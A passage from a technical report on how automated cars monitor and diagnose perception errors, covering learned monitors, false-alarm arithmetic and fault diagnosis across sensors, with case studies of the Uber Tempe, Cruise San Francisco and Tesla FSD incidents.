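| TRIM, more sensitive setting | 95% | 76% |

A monitor that rejected a random fifth of all images would catch a fifth of the errors, so the position check and the image check were hardly better than chance on these images. Only the box monitor was clearly better. Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate results. But three monitors that rejected images at random would produce much the same combined result. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in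 a safety-critical system.

They then added fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to the images. The image check rejected far more of them, but it responded mostly to the disturbance rather than to the detector's errors. In medium fog, it rejected 76% of the images that the detector got wrong and 79% of those the detector got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong in 39% of images, and the check caught only 16% of these errors. Under the heaviest noise, the image check rejected everything, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors, possibly because the detector was not reporting the runway at all and so left the monitor little to check.

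At TRIM's more sensitive setting, an alarm was weak evidence of a miss. Of the frames that set off an alarm, 18% contained a miss, compared with about 15% of all frames. The absence of an alarm was more informative, since only 3.6% of those frames contained a miss. Using several frames instead of one reduced the share of good frames that set off false alarms from 82% to 76%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

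Zimmermann and colleagues report the best result. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Small networks convert each set of values into a list of 64 numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the two lists differ too much. The researchers trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed a person. It scored 0.929 on the COCO photographs, compared with 0.543 for the best check for unfamiliarity. When the threshold was set so that 5% of good images caused false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

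The comparison is uneven, because only the new monitor learned from examples of the detector's failures. Some of the gain may also come from rejecting crowded photographs, in which the detector is more likely to miss at least one person. Running a second large network may take too long for use in a car.

### Rare errors and false alarms

A monitor for dangerous errors on the road would need to do much better than this, because such errors are rare. Suppose perception makes one dangerous error in 10,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 95% of errors and falsely alarms on 1% of good outputs. In a million encounters,

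- there are 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5;
- there are 999,900 good outputs, of which 1%, or about 10,000, set off a false alarm.

The monitor makes undetected errors 20 times rarer, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop about 10,000 times to avoid 95 errors. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 good outputs.

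An alarm multiplies the odds of an error by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The monitor in this example multiplies them by 95. Based on the figures in the table, the runway box monitor multiplies them by about 2.4, and TRIM at its more sensitive setting by 1.25. With a factor of 1.25, an alarm would raise the probability of a dangerous error from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.25 in 10,000, which is still too low to justify braking.

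Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame, a 1% rate would fall to 0.01% for two successive frames. In practice they probably cluster, as missed detections do, because a monitor that flags a wet road as unfamiliar will still flag it a tenth of a second later. The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on the response. Slowing slightly in 1% of encounters might be acceptable, but emergency braking that often would not.

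### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues used their autoencoder in SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a camera-based detector classifies it as a pedestrian or not. The autoencoder rejects detections that look unlike the training data, and the car does not brake for rejected objects.

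SMIRK's designers wanted above all to prevent braking for "ghosts". *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, explains that a human driver can brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but sudden, unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. The priorities would be very different in a car without a driver.

Borg and colleagues trained the system on three simulated adults and a cylinder. Developers tested it with two other adults, a sphere, and a cone, and a separate team then verified it with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube, and a pyramid. These are the results for objects within 80 metres.

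| | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: false detections | 444 | 13 |
| Developers' test: missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification: false detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification: missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

In the developers' test, the autoencoder added only 20 misses in more than 100,000 images. In the verification it added 2,762, of which 2,546 involved the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the businesswoman. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the worker's clothes were unlike anything in the training data. The detector had recognised the worker in nearly every image, so the monitor was rejecting correct detections as unfamiliar.

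This monitor discarded nine correct detections for every false one it removed, because correct detections were far more common. It is still good by the usual measures, since it removed 93% of the false detections and only 1.8% of the correct ones, close to the figures in the base-rate example.

The system also ignores a mistakenly rejected pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, because Borg and colleagues apply the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". They had required that no more than 3% of five-frame windows contain two or more misses. The autoencoder raised the share from 0.13% to 2.3%, which was still within the limit. Without the autoencoder, the system would have failed its requirement on false detections.

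SMIRK therefore met all its requirements even though the monitor had made it miss pedestrians 14 times as often. Tests of the complete system did not expose the problem either. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and it never braked for the geometric shapes.

### Does a learned monitor add a second hidden weakness?

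Critics of learned monitors could point to SMIRK. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of traditional safety monitors, because it makes them reliable, and neural networks are not simple. Sämann and colleagues call the insufficiencies of neural networks "systematic and latent weaknesses", and a neural-network monitor will have its own. If it learned from the same images as the detector, both may miss the flat trailer in low sun. The designers may also accept a weaker detector because they believe the monitor is checking it.

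The reply is that a monitor can have weaknesses and still be useful, provided that it fails on different inputs. Sämann and colleagues themselves suggest using networks with different designs, sensors or training data to monitor one another. What remains after adding a monitor is

P(undetected error) = P(detector wrong) × P(no alarm | detector wrong),

where the last term is the probability that the monitor stays silent when the detector is wrong. If this is 5%, undetected errors become 20 times rarer, even if the monitor is mediocre on images that the detector gets right.

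The results of Zimmermann and colleagues partly support both sides. Their monitor uses DINO, a network that other researchers trained separately, and it predicts misses well on ordinary photographs. They argue that if either network is given something unfamiliar, the two lists of numbers will diverge and set off an alarm. But the monitor helped least where the detector was weakest. When they applied the same threshold to cartoons, the detector still missed about 81% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 87% in all the cartoons. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, which are more relevant to driving, the share of people missed fell only from 34% to 29%.

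To evaluate a monitor for a particular car, engineers need to measure how often it misses dangerous detector errors in each condition, because a monitor that catches 95% of them overall could still miss every one in low sun. They also need to count the correct outputs that the monitor wrongly flags. These false alarms matter most when the monitor can veto a detection, as in SMIRK, because a veto can remove a correctly detected pedestrian from the object list, while a warning cannot.

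The measurement needs a large collection of errors that neither network has learned from. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of errors, engineers must test it on 59 representative errors and see it catch every one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one encounter in 10,000 produces a dangerous error, collecting 59 takes about 590,000 encounters, all checked against an independent reference. A separate result for low sun would need 59 errors that occurred in low sun.

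## Finding the faulty part and responding to it

If the camera reports an empty lane and the lidar reports a stopped vehicle, a monitor that compares them can raise an alarm, but the disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. If the camera has missed a real vehicle, the car has to brake. If the lidar has detected spray rather than a vehicle, hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. Diagnosis means finding out which element is at fault.

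Sensor fusion often doesn't reveal which part is faulty. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying the sensor or the cause.

### How many faults a set of comparisons can identify

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a theory that computer scientists had developed since the late 1960s for groups of processors that test one another. In the paper's diagnostic graph, each element is a point and each consistency test is a line between two points. The graph's structure determines how many simultaneous faults the tests can identify.

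For tests that compare two elements, the theory assumes that two sound elements always agree and that a sound element always disagrees with a faulty one. Two faulty elements may agree or disagree. A system with only a camera and a lidar can make just one comparison, which gives the same result whichever sensor is faulty. Having each sensor check the other separately doesn't help, because the faulty one can wrongly report the sound one as faulty.

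Adding a radar gives three comparisons.

| Faulty element | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar | Either | Disagree | Disagree |

Each single fault produces a different pattern, so three elements are enough to identify a single fault. But if the camera and lidar both miss the stopped vehicle, they may both report an empty lane. The pattern is then the same as for a faulty radar, so the diagnosis identifies the radar as faulty even though it is the only correct sensor.

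In general, identifying up to t faults takes at least 2t + 1 elements. If three of six elements were faulty in the same way, the tests would show two groups of three that disagree, with nothing to indicate which group is sound. At least t other elements must also test each element, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the graph. A ring of five elements in which each tests only the next can identify only one fault, even though five elements would be enough for two. If elements 1 and 2 both fail, element 1 may wrongly pass element 2, and no other element tests element 2.

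These assumptions are hard to meet in perception. A limit on simultaneous faults is reasonable when faults are independent, but heavy spray can affect several sensors at once. Two working sensors can also disagree because only one has a clear view.

The number of identifiable faults also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) calculated this number for Apollo's obstacle detection software in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. If a test fails whenever anything it covers is faulty, the software can always identify up to five faults. If a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, for example because two detectors make the same mistake, the limit is three. If a test may pass whenever any fault is present, the limit is zero, so no diagnosis is guaranteed to be correct, although many may be. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, and the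 researchers assumed their tests were of this kind when they ran their deterministic method.

### Diagnosis in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator through ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road. Every 0.3 seconds, their software compared the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software in pairs. It ran 18 tests, checking each of the six pairs for different numbers of objects, positions at least 2.5 metres apart, and different labels.

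The researchers tried several ways to turn the test results into a diagnosis. The deterministic method searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. A factor graph, a network of probabilities, learns from examples how often each test is wrong and searches for the most probable combination of faults. A much simpler rule always assigns the fault to the less trusted of the two elements involved in a failed test, with the camera trusted least and the radar most.

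| Method | Correct judgements about object lists | Correct judgements about elements |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Blame the less trusted element | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The percentages for object lists overstate performance because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The published figures imply that the test data contained 146 faults in 1,980 judgements, so a program that never reported a fault would have been right 92.6% of the time. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 faults and reported 17 that did not exist. It was also worse than the simple rules at detecting that something was wrong (76.7% against 89.1%), because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

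The test for missing objects compares only how many objects each sensor reports in the area both cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian and also reports an object that isn't there, the counts match and the test passes. The position test may then raise an alarm, but for a misplaced object instead of a missing one.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 8.43 m/s. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.19 seconds before the collision. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. Because the camera and lidar agreed, the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds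 before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

### Other ways to find the cause

Possenti and colleagues review a method that resolves disagreements between camera and lidar by assuming that the radar is always right. This works until the radar develops a fault, after which the method may identify a working sensor as faulty.

One fault can also set off many alarms. In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a sensor failure in an automated shuttle triggered alarms in several parts of the system, including some with no direct link to the sensor. The framework puts dependent groups of alarms into an "ignore" state so the original cause stands out. However, a second, unrelated fault in an ignored group could stay hidden until someone repairs the sensor.

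Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, do without redundant sensors. They give each possible fault a probability w and update it after every test result r:

w(i, new) = w(i) × p(r | fault i) / Σ w(j) × p(r | fault j),

where the sum runs over all the faults under consideration. The results include how many landmarks the camera can find and how sharp the image is. If two faults predict similar results, the software moves the robot to a position where the predictions differ. In a simulation of a spacecraft near an asteroid, every method the researchers tried identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the one that deliberately turned the spacecraft identified all the mild ones. The method assumes a single fault at a time, and a car in traffic has far less freedom to turn for a better view.

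### Testing the monitor itself

If a monitor never raises an alarm, either perception is working well or the monitor is broken. Engineers can settle this fairly conclusively for an error-correcting decoder by feeding it every error pattern that the code is designed to handle. A 32-bit word with seven check bits has 39 possible single-bit errors and 741 double-bit errors, so the test needs 780 patterns.

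At start-up, the car could test its perception monitor by replaying a few stored scenes and checking that the monitor raises the same alarms as it did in the factory. During a drive, the software could delete a vehicle from the monitor's copy of the camera's object list and check that the monitor raises an alarm when it compares that copy with the radar data. The planner would still receive the real list.

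Such tests would reveal a corrupted memory or a disconnected alarm, but not a functional insufficiency. A monitor that could not recognise a certain kind of error when it left the factory will still match its factory results. Deleting a vehicle from the list can show that the comparison works, but not that the radar would detect a flat trailer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives a similar example, in which a robot may grasp the wrong cup without setting off any system-health alarm.

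Engineers can test more widely before a car goes on sale. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) that imitate sensor faults in recorded data at four levels of severity. The software labels every altered frame with the type of fault and the affected part, so engineers can check whether a diagnosis identifies the right part. If each routine at each level needs 59 trials to show a 95% detection rate, a full test takes 94 × 4 × 59, or about 22,000 trials. The result would still apply only to imitated faults occurring one at a time, not to the 4,371 possible pairs.

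*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects faults such as a blocked lens or a misaligned lidar and examines how the whole car drives. This can also show whether the car responds properly to an alarm.

### Choosing a response

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, analysed more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when a test car left automated mode) reported to California's vehicle authority for 2021. Insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. They also watched about ten hours of road-test videos and found 71 scenes with output insufficiencies. They judged that 62 of these could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. They sorted output insufficiencies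 into 16 types in four categories, which call for different responses.

| Category | Types | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | A missed object | Use another sensor |
| Traffic rule | 2 | A misread sign | Slow down and check the map |
| Motion plan | 3 | An unsafe path | Reject the plan |
| Operational design domain | 3 | Heavy rain classified as light | Restrict the function or stop |

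Ignoring one sensor disrupts the trip least, but it requires a correct diagnosis and reduces redundancy. A car that had three sensors now has two, which can reveal the next fault but not which sensor has it. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor also cannot solve the problem of a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck.

A car can slow down without first identifying the faulty part. At 20 m/s, it has two seconds before it must brake for an obstacle 80 metres ahead. At 15 m/s, it would have 3.8 seconds. Slowing down is therefore a reasonable first response to an uncertain alarm, provided that the traffic behind can slow down too.

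The car can also hand control to the driver, but Fu and colleagues warn that the driver may not have time to take over. If no driver is available, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, the state it moves to when it cannot complete its trip, such as a safe stop. Stopping in the lane requires little perception but leaves the car exposed to traffic. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car has to change lanes to get there, possibly relying on the sensor that caused the alarm.

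Fu and colleagues propose Daruma, a design intended to keep the car driving. Several complete driving systems, or channels, run in parallel, and each produces a model of the surroundings and a planned path. Daruma checks every path against every model, so three channels give nine combinations, and it gives control to the channel with the best overall safety score. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both plans may be safe, so the car need not stop just because they differ. A majority vote could also overrule the only channel that has detected a pedestrian. Checking every path against that channel's model would at least reveal the risk.

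The evidence for Daruma is indirect because the researchers did not test Daruma itself. They ran three driving systems one after another through the same simulated traffic while a script drove the car. They found 42 insufficiencies, nine each in Apollo and Autoware.Auto and 24 in openpilot. Apollo was the most capable overall, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier. So switching channels could sometimes help. The researchers knew which system was right about the cyclist because the simulator contained the correct answer, but a car on the road would have to work out which system was right through diagnosis.

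Many perception failures need no response. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) compare the scene the car perceives with other scenes that could be real, given the diagnosed failure. They estimate the probability that the planned path looks safe in the perceived scene but is risky in an alternative one. In 100 simulated scenarios, their method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 that ended in a collision and in 5 of the other 76. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards the car, raised an alarm for 96% of the collisions, but about three quarters of its alarms were unnecessary.

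The alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, though the median was only 3.03 seconds. The researchers created the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the simulator's correct answer. The results therefore measure how well the method estimates risk when the diagnosis is nearly perfect. A real monitor would often give the method worse information.

### From error to completed stop

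Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, its camera misses the stopped vehicle, and its radar first reports the vehicle at 80 metres. The table uses the 0.3-second test interval from the Apollo experiments and the 0.29 seconds that Antonante and colleagues' method took on average to estimate risk. It assumes that the software waits for a second failed test and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond.

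| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next comparison | Up to 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Confirm with a second comparison | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Identify the faulty sensor | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.1 m |
| Estimate the risk | 0.29 s | 5.8 m |
| Brakes respond | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 4 s | 40 m |
| **Total** | **5.1 s** | **61.8 m** |

The car stops about 18 metres short of the vehicle. If it handed over to the driver after estimating the risk, 62 metres would remain, and the driver would have to start braking within 1.1 seconds. A driver looking at a phone would be unlikely to manage that.

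A correct alarm can fail to prevent a crash if it comes too late or if the car has no rule for responding to it. If the radar first reports the vehicle at 20 metres, the car hits it before the brakes respond. Antonante and colleagues suggest that designers can add an "unknown" fault to the list of possible diagnoses, but they leave others to decide how the car should respond to one.

An alarm can also come too late, or the car can respond to it wrongly. If the radar first reports the vehicle at 55 metres, the car brakes but still hits it at about 8 m/s. In the deer scenario, a car that braked only while the alarm lasted could have released the brakes when the deer left the radar's view. Braking until a sensor confirms that the road is clear would prevent this, but it would also make the car brake for longer after every false alarm.

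A car can correctly detect that something has happened and still respond with the wrong manoeuvre. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but it is dangerous if someone is trapped under the car, as a pedestrian was when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in San Francisco in October 2023.

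## Accidents in which undetected errors combined

The Cruise crash is one of the few accidents with a public record of what an automated car perceived from moment to moment. An even more detailed record exists for a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Neither investigation reported a broken sensor.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before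 impact and continued to detect her until the crash, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
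| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from an assumed goal, which depended on the label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as standing still with each new label, and as travelling along the next lane when a label lasted a little longer.

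She walked roughly 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, judging by the lane widths. The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a marked crossing only if it consistently labelled the person as a pedestrian. Counting missed detections would have revealed almost no problem.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The system then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded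 an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 17 m/s.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s.

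But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the SUV would still have hit her at nearly 16 m/s. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 11 m/s. All three calculations leave out the time the brakes take to respond.

Uber's system, while driving, switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 16 km/h. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the SUV was travelling slightly faster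 than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was meant to work.

Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the system's weaknesses. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the SUV was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars the previous autumn. A camera recorded the remaining operator's face, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

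The changing labels, the wrong predictions and the operator's inattention were all undetected errors. A rule that an object must not change class, like those Balakrishnan and colleagues formalised, would have raised an alarm within half a second of the first detection, but it might also have raised many false alarms. The one-second delay left a recognised danger unhandled. The gentle slowdown was a mishandled response because it was far too weak and too late.

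Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that the cars routinely encountered people crossing outside marked crossings. The weakness had therefore probably been active many times before the crash without causing harm, because the operator was attentive or there was a gap in traffic.

Any one of three changes might have prevented the death. The NTSB put the operator's failure to watch the road first in its statement of probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Keeping the woman's earlier positions might also have been enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact the SUV was 74 metres away, and moderate braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in 40 metres. Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked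 in time. But that software differed from the old version in several ways, so the simulation does not show that keeping the positions would have been enough. Of the technical changes, leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on has the best evidence, because Volvo's simulation tested that change alone.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) presents a timeline assembled from the redacted version of Exponent's report.

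The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later. The software then dropped her track and recognised her only intermittently.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) gave a more favourable picture, reporting Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This finding fits the period before the Nissan hit her, but not the two seconds before the robotaxi hit her.

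The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay of the brakes. The software commanded braking about half a second later, after the car had travelled another 4.4 metres. It was responding to an obstacle it had not identified. Detecting occupied space without classifying it partly compensated for losing track of the pedestrian, but the braking came too late, and the car hit her at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).

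The collision software classified this as a side impact. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was ...* quotes Exponent's explanation that the lidar sensors could detect little of the pedestrian just before impact except one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the car's response depended partly on the inferred location of the impact. In this case, the car pulled over.

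A second error worsened the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and set off again 0.05 seconds later with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Her legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement, and the software misclassified this as a problem with the car and slowed to a stop. The stop limited her injuries, as the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

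The car lost track of the person, mislabeled the collision as a side impact and failed to recognize that she was under the car, and it detected none of these errors. It briefly detected her legs but did not act on the detection. It also correctly registered that a collision had occurred, but responded wrongly by pulling over.

Koopman notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. Cruise still recalled the software. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said the software could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. A US recall can therefore address a problem in a system that worked as built, which ISO 21448 treats separately from faults.

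The dragging would have been easier to prevent than the collision, which the car could have avoided only by braking half a second earlier. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move again. That rule would have worked even though the car had misidentified the collision and its lane, so it is the single change most likely to have stopped the dragging. However, a car that waits after every minor bump blocks the road, and San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

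### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns an alleged defect in a monitor: in reduced visibility, the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The driver must supervise FSD, but without a warning may not realise that the cameras no longer capture the road clearly.

NHTSA found more crashes when it reviewed Tesla's answers to its first questions. According to the agency's summary, in each crash FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If that is right, the same glare or dust caused both the detector and its monitor to fail, and the cars had only cameras, so no other kind of sensor could reveal the error.

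The agency is also examining what happens after a successful detection. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks for details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it is not evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

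The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes and covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, in which the agency gathers evidence to decide whether to seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) lists about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto, a trade publication, reports that the agency is checking six more crashes for a possible link.

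Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts, false braking and the radar document. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case. The claims about FSD are therefore still allegations, unlike the NTSB's findings about Tempe.

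If the allegations are correct, the errors were undetected in the crashes where FSD did not recognise the poor visibility, and mishandled in those where it warned the driver too late. Some errors may also have been unhandled. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list alerts that were not shown to the driver, and such an alert shortly before a crash would mean that the software had recognised the problem but had not warned the driver.

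No single change would clearly have prevented all nine crashes. According to Tesla's analysis, the updated check would probably not have affected six of them. A sensor that works through glare and dust could in principle have detected the vehicle ahead, and an earlier, louder warning could have helped an inattentive driver. Testing either idea would require the recordings from each crash.

### Limits of accident evidence

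Three cases are too few to show what is typical. Even if they were a random sample, a feature found in all three, such as a late response, might be present in only 37% of such accidents, because the chance of all three having it would still be about 5% (0.37³). But they were not chosen at random. Investigators examined the Tempe and San Francisco accidents in detail because the outcomes were so serious, and NHTSA selected the Tesla crashes because visibility was poor.

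Hindsight makes the right response look more obvious than it was. Koopman cites Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of the pedestrian in such a collision, though Exponent thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Simulating one known crash also cannot show what harm a change would do on other drives. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a loop about 1.6 km long. Unnecessary braking could do considerable harm at higher speeds. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

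Companies hold most of the data. In Tempe, the NTSB could compare Uber's records of the SUV's motion with those from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two were consistent, but only Uber's system had recorded the changing labels. Cruise chose and paid the firm that investigated its crash, and the published version of the report omits details such as which way the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her.

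The public record of some recent crashes has too little detail to classify the errors. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. The cars may have braked for objects that did not exist, or responded to a real problem by stopping in a dangerous place, and these explanations would call for different remedies.

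The most serious gap is that nobody counts the combinations of errors that end harmlessly. Suppose changing labels preceded every collision with a pedestrian. The probability of a collision when labels change, compared with the average encounter, would then be

P(collision | labels change) / P(collision) = 1 / P(labels change).

If labels change in half of all encounters with pedestrians, a change means only twice the average risk, and an alarm based on changes would be nearly useless. If they change in one encounter in 1,000, a change means 1,000 times the average risk, and the alarm would be valuable. The accident report alone does not show how often labels change, but the logs of the 50,000 earlier trips on the Tempe route might, if Uber recorded and kept the labels.
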